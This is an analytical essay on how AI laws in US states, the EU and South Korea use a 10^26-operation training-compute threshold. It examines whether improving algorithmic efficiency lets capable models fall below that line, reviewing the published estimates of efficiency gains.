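# Algorithmic efficiency and the 10^26 FLOP threshold: can models pass expert level below the legal compute line?

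## Training compute and the laws that draw a line at 10^26 operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and South Korea have used it to identify the most capable models, which they worry could help someone build a weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. A company that trains a model above it takes on legal duties, such as publishing safety documents and reporting serious incidents, most of which do not apply to companies that stay below it.

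Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less compute, which is a problem for a fixed threshold. Algorithmic efficiency means how little training compute a method needs to reach a given capability. As it improves, a modest training run can produce abilities that once took an enormous one. A developer might then build a model that matches human specialists on a demanding test while using far fewer than 10^26 operations, and a law meant for such models would not cover it. Whether this has already happened depends partly on which tests are used and partly on how training compute is counted.

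### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, the unit chip makers use to rate the speed of their products. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centers, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. One chip would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26. Developers reach that total in months by running tens of thousands of newer chips at once.

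Anyone with the data-center records can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, gives the example of a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. If the chips ran at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the training took about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

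Outsiders rarely have those records, so they usually work from the model's design instead:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) used to process each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) processed in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many operations, or four.

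DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how the sum goes. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, so:

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of 10^26. To reach the threshold, DeepSeek would have had to train the same design on about 450 trillion tokens, or train a model with 1.1 trillion active parameters on the same data.

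The formula counts only active parameters, the ones used to process a given token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only a small part of them for each token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 operations, about eighteen times too many. The European Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other models, its more general rule multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which again means counting only active parameters.

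The result is a rough estimate. It omits some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, and it covers only pre-training, the main run on a huge body of text, not the fine-tuning that follows. But the European Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, and Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at about 1 percent of pre-training compute in the usual case and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Corrections of that size are far too small to close a thirtyfold gap.

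### Why legislators chose compute

More compute has tended to produce more capable models. Empirical scaling laws describe how a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls as training compute increases, and models with lower loss also tend to do better at practical tasks. Developers acted on this, and the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010.

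Training compute is only indirectly related to risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of compute in law, say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is tight. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. How much harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself, which no count of operations can capture. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk.

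Heim and Koessler's case for basing laws on training compute is mostly practical. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, using figures it needs for its own budget. Having the number early matters if a regulator wants the developer to protect the model from theft during training. Capability tests can't be run until the model exists, and nobody knows how many users it will have until after its release. A cloud company can check the compute figure by looking at chip use, without seeing the developer's code or data. Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million and a run of 10^25 about $7 million, so a high threshold excludes universities and most start-ups without the law having to define them.

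Heim and Koessler's remaining argument, that compute is hard to game, bears most directly on algorithmic efficiency. A developer might escape a law based on benchmark scores by lowering a model's scores while leaving its real abilities nearly intact, whereas cutting training compute makes the model weaker and presumably safer. They acknowledge that this holds only for a given architecture and training algorithm. Although better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, Heim and Koessler regard this as the ordinary progress of the field, since nobody is doing it to evade the law. That seems a fair point about motives, but it does not help a regulator much, because a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is outside a 10^26 definition whatever its developer intended.

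More broadly, they argue that compute should serve as an initial filter for choosing which models get a closer look, and that evaluations of those models should then determine what the developer has to do. Because compute is a crude measure, it should trigger only light duties, such as notifying a regulator and running tests, while heavier duties should depend on the results. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and investigates further only if it does. The EU classifies online platforms as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users.

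Treating the threshold as a first filter is a good reply to the complaint that it catches harmless models (over-inclusion). The developer does some paperwork, the evaluations find no danger, and a sensible regulator lifts the remaining requirements. It is a much weaker reply to the complaint that the threshold misses dangerous models (under-inclusion), because models below the threshold never get a closer look, so nothing later in the process corrects the mistake. Heim and Koessler accept that a high threshold carries this risk.

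### Where 10^26 came from

The 10^26 threshold entered law through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order targeted "dual-use foundation models", which it defined mainly by ability. According to the Federal Register (2023), such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. One example is making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

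A company planning a training run would have struggled to know in advance whether its model would fit that description. So the drafters told the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions, and set an interim threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies that exceeded the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished model and how they protected it, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

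The 10^26 line was therefore a placeholder. The order doesn't explain why its drafters chose that power of ten, and there was no released model from which to judge what 10^26 operations would produce. Heim and Koessler wrote that, as of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model that large. They estimated that the most advanced models of the time used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and they interpreted the American line as a deliberate attempt to cover the next generation. That is a reasonable aim for a reporting rule, but nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^26 or that models below it were safe.

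President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary federal review of advanced models. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes a different way of deciding which models the new order covers, based on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. By then, states had adopted the earlier order's 10^26 threshold and its phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

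### The definitions now in force or proposed

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI. All three set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls their threshold definitions "materially identical". California's SB 53 (codified text from the legal database CounselStack) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026,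 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition.

The table compares these with the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* gives the proposal's terms.

| Law | Line (operations) | What the count includes | Duties that also depend on money | Standing in December 2026 |
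|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material changes | Revenue above $500 million: heavier duties, including a published safety framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Revenue above $500 million: framework, risk summaries, filing with the state | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
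| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Revenue above $500 million: framework and yearly outside audit | Mostly from January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a rebuttable presumption | All compute meant to raise capability before release, including fine-tuning and some synthetic data | None | In force |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more, plus two other tests | Cumulative training compute | None for the safety duties | In force; fines mostly deferred |
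| FRONTIER Act (US federal) | More than 10^26 | Original run and later substantial modifications | Two higher tiers, by revenue and AI spending | Proposed |

DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, falls below every line in the table, including the European one.

Legislators counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning against the advice of Heim and Koessler, who wanted to count only pre-training. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that developers fine-tune so often that measuring compute again each time would be a burden with little benefit. Their estimate that fine-tuning adds about 1 percent to training compute dates from 2024. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so the legislators' choice now makes more sense than the advice.

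In the American states, crossing 10^26 operations alone brings fairly light duties. In New York, a frontier developer of any size must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Only a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including its affiliates', passed $500 million in the previous calendar year, has to produce the documents that would tell an outsider most. These companies must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments for each model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also apply only to large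 developers. Illinois adds an annual independent audit, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as a first for a state AI law.

The revenue condition compounds the effect of the compute line. A young company with an unusually efficient training method might be below both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. If it later crossed the compute line but its revenue stayed below $500 million, it would still have to tell the public very little about what its model could do.

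The definition of "catastrophic risk" also leaves a gap. All three states define it as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the listed routes is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so the lawmakers had expert ability in mind. But a frontier model is by definition one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 that gave the same help would not pose a "catastrophic risk" in the statutory sense. Voluntary reporting may fill a little of the gap. The Illinois act, for example, encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller foundation models.

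An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million. A separate clause covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it would have reached some models well below 10^26 operations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves distilled models out. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

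The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training compute above that level creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a category chiefly meant for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A provider may rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on other grounds, such as the quality of its training data or its number of users. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) points out that California and New York have no equivalent power. This is probably the most important difference between the European and state rules for a capable model trained with little compute. Whatever its revenue, a provider in the systemic-risk category must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce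 its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

Europe also has the most detailed guidance on which compute counts. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should in principle include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic training data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is publicly accessible. The guidelines exclude compute used for safety testing, for experiments that only informed the researchers, and for training the stronger model in a distillation. Every operation counts the same regardless of its numerical precision, so switching to the less precise, faster arithmetic that newer chips favor does not lower a developer's total. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will enforce the act based on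 them.

South Korea's law took effect on January 22, 2026. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government briefing for exporters, lists training compute above 10^26 FLOP among the criteria for the law's safety duties, along with state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the duties apply only if a model meets all three criteria, and they fall on the company that trained it. (Eichen gives the figure in operations per second, but the test concerns a cumulative total.) The law also has revenue tests, which help decide whether a foreign company must appoint a representative in Korea. The regulator is generally not imposing fines during 2026.

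The legal basis for Korea's threshold is somewhat uncertain. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the final decree omits the safety provisions that appeared in earlier drafts. If that is right, the threshold may rest on ministry guidance, which Eichen calls interpretive and not binding. Eichen and the International Trade Administration still treat 10^26 as the working standard. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that lists training compute as one of several criteria for "critical AI".

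The FRONTIER Act would return the 10^26 threshold to federal law. Every developer above it would have to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain a federally licensed outside body to assess its safety measures continuously. The spending tests improve on the states' revenue test because they would cover a company that spends heavily on training and sells little, but they would not address a company that has learned to train cheaply. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the bill would also bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations for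 catastrophic risk from frontier AI, a provision aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

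## What algorithmic efficiency is and how fast it improves

It is hard to establish how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by between 3× and 60× a year. At the lower rate, a tenfold fall takes about two years, and at the higher rate, less than seven months. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use one name for several measurements.

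### Efficiency, compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a particular level of capability. Suppose one developer reached a certain test score in 2024 with 10^25 operations, and another reached the same score in 2025 with 2.5 × 10^24. Efficiency at that score improved fourfold. The improvement might have been quite different at a higher or lower score.

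Compute-equivalent gain puts a number on a single new method. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement without the method. If the old method needs C_old operations to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C_new, then:

Compute-equivalent gain = C_old / C_new

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calculates the efficiency gain from the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The basic Transformer matched the best earlier system for translating English into French with 3.3 × 10^18 training operations instead of 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of more than 20×. A larger Transformer, compared with a stronger rival, shows a gain of more than 50×.

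Developers use the same quantity to decide what goes into a training run. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam team first trains a series of increasingly large models with its existing recipe and fits a curve to the results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and b is a negative number that sets how quickly the rest falls. The team then trains with the proposed change, notes the new loss L, and solves the curve for the compute that the old recipe would have needed to reach it. Dividing by the compute actually used gives the gain:

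Gain = ((L − c) / a)^(1/b) / C

The team keeps a change only if the gain holds up across model sizes.

In published fits for language models, b is often close to −0.1, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. At that value, cutting the reducible part of the loss by 5 percent has the same effect as using 67 percent more compute, and halving it has the same effect as using about a thousand times as much. Small errors in measuring loss therefore cause large errors in estimated efficiency.

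Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. A model trained in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations, using methods four times as efficient as those of 2024, has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26 in 2024 terms. A regulator applying a 10^26 threshold would count only the 3 × 10^25 operations.

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability. If a model reached a score with 4 × 10^24 operations, and the lowest-compute model to match it a year later used 2 × 10^23, catch-up progress was 20× a year. Frontier progress is the amount that improved methods add to the capability of the most capable models of the day. It is harder to measure, because doing so properly requires knowing how an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave it.

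### Cheaper chips and cheaper answers

Better hardware lowers the price of an operation without changing how many operations a model needs. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million one year, chips that are 1.5 times as cost-effective cut the price to about $47 million the next, but the run still uses 10^26 operations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that compute per dollar has grown by about 1.5× a year for six decades, and spending on AI hardware by about 2.5× a year over the last decade. Together they explain why the largest training runs grew about 4× a year. When algorithmic efficiency is included, effective compute grows about 10× a year, on what the paper treats as a conservative estimate. Of these three factors, only algorithmic efficiency helps a developer stay under a fixed limit on operations.

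The same goes for speed. Sanderson and colleagues tested FlashAttention, which arranges part of a Transformer's arithmetic so that the chip spends less time moving data. It cut the training time of their larger model from 484 minutes to 320, but its compute-equivalent gain was 1.00, which means no gain.

Prices for using finished models have fallen even faster, and people sometimes quote them as evidence of algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites falls of 9× to 900× a year in the price of a fixed level of performance. For models with downloadable weights, the price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell 3.22× a year after adjusting for hardware (90 percent interval 1.54 to 6.75).

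Some of the remaining fall in price comes from pricing decisions, and some from developers using extra training compute to make a model cheaper to run, for instance by training a small model for much longer. As a rough rule, using ten to a hundred times more training compute cuts the cost of each answer tenfold. The price of an ability can therefore fall while the compute used in training rises, so price charts are poor evidence about a training compute threshold.

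### Fitting a trend to many models

Hernandez and Brown made one of the first careful measurements in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They looked for later models that matched the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with less compute. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7× a year. Hernandez and Brown thought this figure might greatly understate progress because it covers only an ability that AlexNet already had. For a new ability, the proper comparison is with the compute older methods would have needed, which might be astronomical.

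The most cited figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who fitted a scaling law to results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The law predicts a model's performance from its size, the amount of data and the date, with the effect of the date standing in for better methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7× a year, which most people round to 3×. The interval is equivalent to roughly 1.8× to 6.3× a year, close to the "2-6x" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

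Anson Ho, the lead author, has since become less confident in this estimate. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026), a newsletter post from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, gives a much wider interval of 1.5× to 64× after an update to the data. Ho also accepts a more basic criticism, that the statistical model wrongly treats every developer in a given year as equally good at training. The estimate is too low if the developers with the best methods tend to train the biggest models, because the fit then attributes their success to compute, and too high if they tend to train smaller ones. Ho reports a calculation in which the true rate is as much as nine times slower than the published one.

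### A common capability scale

Language models soon score close to full marks on most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so few stay useful long enough to show a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assigns each model one capability number and each benchmark one difficulty number, then uses an S-shaped curve to predict the model's score from the difference between them. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

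They then related capability to training compute:

Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises for a given increase in compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

Estimating k requires models that share a recipe and differ only in size. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, provided enough data and gave an average slope of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. This implies that algorithmic efficiency improved by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6× a year.

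The estimate is very sensitive to k because k is inside an exponential. Llama 2's slope of 0.20 gives 4× a year, and Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 gives 20×. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1× and 50×. Estimating k from every model with a known compute figure gives 2.7×, while a simple regression on compute and release date gives 20×. Following the developers with the best methods, whether or not their models were the most capable, gives 9×. All these estimates come from the same project and largely the same data, so the spread between 2.7× and 20× reflects choices of method more than changes in the industry.

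Ho, Denain and colleagues also ran a more direct check. They sorted models into narrow bands of capability, took the first model in each band, and looked for later models in the band that had used less compute. Across ten bands, the compute needed fell by 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They trust this method less than their main one, and give an example of how it can go wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year, so it is more likely that xAI used a lot of compute for the level of performance it reached.

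### Matching models that already exist

Scher (2025) made the direct comparison the main method in a LessWrong forum post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. This choice is reasonable because the Rosetta Stone estimate depends on a slope drawn from only twelve Llama models, whereas direct matching can use many more models.

Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks that the testing company Artificial Analysis publishes. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher picked out the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. At the median level, the compute needed fell 16× a year. The average across levels, using weights Scher set by judgement, was 57× a year, rounded to 60× in the title.

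The median is a safer summary than the average, which a single extreme value can raise sharply. At one level, the line implies a fall of nearly 30,000× a year. The first model at that level was xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute. Algorithms are very unlikely to have improved tenfold in that week. One commenter objected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, both widely regarded as wasteful. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

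The commenter raised other problems that are harder to dismiss. Developers tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Many newer models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. All three problems exaggerate the gain. Taking other studies into account, Scher estimated a gain of 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×. Despite their disagreement, Scher and the commenter made fairly similar forecasts of how far the compute needed for one particular score would fall over the following year, with Scher predicting 20-fold and the commenter about 13-fold.

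For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on benchmarks, which is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of roughly 40 a year. It also reasons at length, and it costs more to use than its larger predecessor because its answers are so much longer.

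### Testing innovations one at a time

Controlled experiments can show which innovations produced the gain, unlike comparisons between released models. But researchers outside the large companies can afford these experiments only at small scale.

Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one innovation at a time to a plain baseline. In the smaller model, layer normalization (which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range) gave a gain of 1.84×, and rotary position embeddings (a way of encoding word order) gave 1.87×. Those two and FlashAttention together gave 3.48×, but this is not an annual rate, because the techniques appeared over several years. In the larger model, the same combination gave only 1.80×. Sanderson and colleagues class these innovations as "compute-independent", meaning they help at every scale.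 They did help at both scales tested, but the combined gain fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size, so these results are a weak basis for predictions about models thousands of times larger.

Two other techniques, multi-query attention and sparse attention, made the smaller model less efficient and had close to no effect on the larger one's efficiency. Sanderson and colleagues take this to suggest that some innovations help only with enough compute. The evidence is thin because it comes from two model sizes, and the figures aren't quite consistent. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline, but its reported gain is below 1, which would mean it made the model less efficient.

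Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data as well as algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two using up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed by 12×, and better recipes cut it by 3.7×. Switching both from their 2019 versions to their 2025 versions cut it by about 15×, or 1.57× a year, well below the 44× product of the two gains.

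That is about half the usual figure of 3×. Patel and Han give several reasons, including that they left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts, and that their models may have been too small to benefit from many of the innovations.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines the question of size in the most depth. The trend that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found implies a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. To identify the innovations responsible, Gundlach and colleagues tested the best-known ones in small models. Most gave gains of less than 2× each. Together they gave 7.9×, although multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7×. Even with generous allowances for innovations that they couldn't test, the total stayed below 100×.

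They explain this by treating compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), rather than a single number. The new method with C / f(C) operations matches the old method with C operations. An innovation is scale-independent if f is constant, but if f rises with C, it gives a larger gain to people with more compute.

To find out which kind the Transformer is, they trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap kept widening as the models grew. They extrapolate the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they take as typical training compute for a notable model in 2023, and estimate that moving from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 at that scale. The "Chinchilla"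 rule, that developers should put more of their compute into data and less into model size, contributes a further factor of 3.7. All other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year, and the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

On this account, much of the apparently steady flow of discoveries came from the same two discoveries, whose benefits increased as compute budgets grew. The measured rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without changing the design. The developer's efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but it has a constant 2× advantage when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

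*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the idea with two formulas. Researchers normally assume that capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms, and they calculate A as whatever compute fails to explain. An extreme alternative is:

Capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A is 100. A developer with T = 10 gets a capability of 10 × 10 = 100, and better algorithms would add nothing. With T = 50, the same algorithms give 50 × 50 = 2,500. Compute grew fivefold but capability grew 25-fold, so someone using the standard formula would credit the extra factor of five to algorithmic progress.

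For a developer working under a compute threshold, the relevant rate is progress at a fixed budget, which would be slower than the headline rates if Gundlach and colleagues are right. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which uses an earlier version of their figures, calculates that holding compute at 10^18 operations lengthens the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. Most of that slower progress comes from the one-time switch to Transformers. But 10^18 is a tiny budget. A company training at 5 × 10^25 already gets nearly all the benefit of scale that a company at 10^26 gets, so scale-dependence puts it at little disadvantage to its larger rivals, although it misses the further gains that come from increasing compute.

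There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this work. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results stop short of 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. A modest error in the slope would change the total considerably. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had tested for changing slopes in their own data, found almost no effect, and left them out of their main model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises the possibility that researchers found methods that suit large budgets because their budgets were growing, and that under a fixed limit they would have looked for different ones.

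The effect could be stronger than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. They treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought cites two studies that put the gain at 7× and 20× and found that it grows with compute.

### Why the published rates disagree

Estimates of algorithmic progress may measure different things even when the numbers agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three familiar figures. Epoch AI's halving time of eight months concerns pre-training compute. The figure of about 4× a year is an insider's guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The estimate of 3× a year comes from the prices of using models.

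Measured progress in efficiency depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable on six benchmarks at each level of pre-training compute. On four of the six, the limit fitted to earlier models still held for later ones. In mathematics it kept rising, so measuring efficiency on mathematics alone would show faster progress than using the other tests. Tuning to popular benchmarks probably also inflates measured progress, though perhaps not by much. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that models looked more capable on benchmarks that AI companies advertise than on ones they don't, but the gap was less than three months' worth of progress and could have been chance.

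Most of these studies also count gains from better data as algorithmic, because they attribute any fall in training compute to algorithms. For this reason, Ho now prefers the term "software progress" in the Epoch AI post. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient, but their designs don't look different enough for that. Ho suspects that better training data, including text written by other AI models, explains much of the gap.

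Distillation can inflate the figures further, since the usual count of training compute includes the small model but not the larger one whose outputs it was trained on. The size of this effect is unclear. Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate fell from 6× to 5× when they put known distilled models back into their data, but companies often don't disclose which models they distilled.

The gap between catching up and advancing the frontier may be the most important reason. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that compute at the frontier grew by almost 5,000× over the period it covers, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed only 7.5×. Below the frontier, the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by as much as 8,000× over the same period, because of shared methods, individual companies' techniques and features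 of particular models. Catching up is easier because the follower knows that the goal is attainable, can often read how someone else reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs.

The same paper finds that developers differ by up to 61× in the compute they need for a given capability. That gap is as large as the highest disputed estimate of annual efficiency gains, so the compute a particular model needs may depend as much on who trained it as on when it was trained.

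Finally, most of the estimates mostly leave out post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run, because companies publish little about how much compute it uses. Post-training has driven much of the recent improvement in AI. The Epoch AI post cites an estimate that the arrival of reasoning models was equivalent to about a 10× increase in training compute on some benchmarks, which would be a one-time gain on top of any yearly trend. Ho's best guess for the overall rate, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×, though Ho says the guess might change from one day to the next.

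### The rates to carry forward

| Compute needed falls each year by | Source | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | Patel and Han | Public recipes and data in very small models, 2019–2025 |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues | Known pre-training innovations compared with an LSTM, extended to 2023 budgets |
| About 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training compute for fixed performance, 2012–2023 |
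| 6× (1× to 50×) | Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed capability score, from the trend among leading models |
| 10× (2× to 50×) | Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training, including data and post-training |
| 16× (median), 20× (overall view, 2× to 200×) | Scher | Catch-up with capabilities that earlier models had shown, 2023–2025 |
| 57× | Scher | The same catch-up data, averaged with weights chosen by judgement |

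A reasonable working range is 3× to 20× a year, with 10× as a middle value. The low end covers only pre-training, during a decade without reasoning models, and the high end covers catch-up on benchmarks during a period of unusually fast change. The 60× figure is too sensitive to a few unusual models to be the central estimate, though it could hold for particular capabilities over short periods. Catch-up rates are the most relevant to a law with a fixed threshold, because the usual worry is that a large model shows a dangerous ability first and a smaller one then matches it. If the worry is instead that a model below the threshold will do something no earlier model could, the slower frontier rates are a better guide.

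## Capability that the training count leaves out
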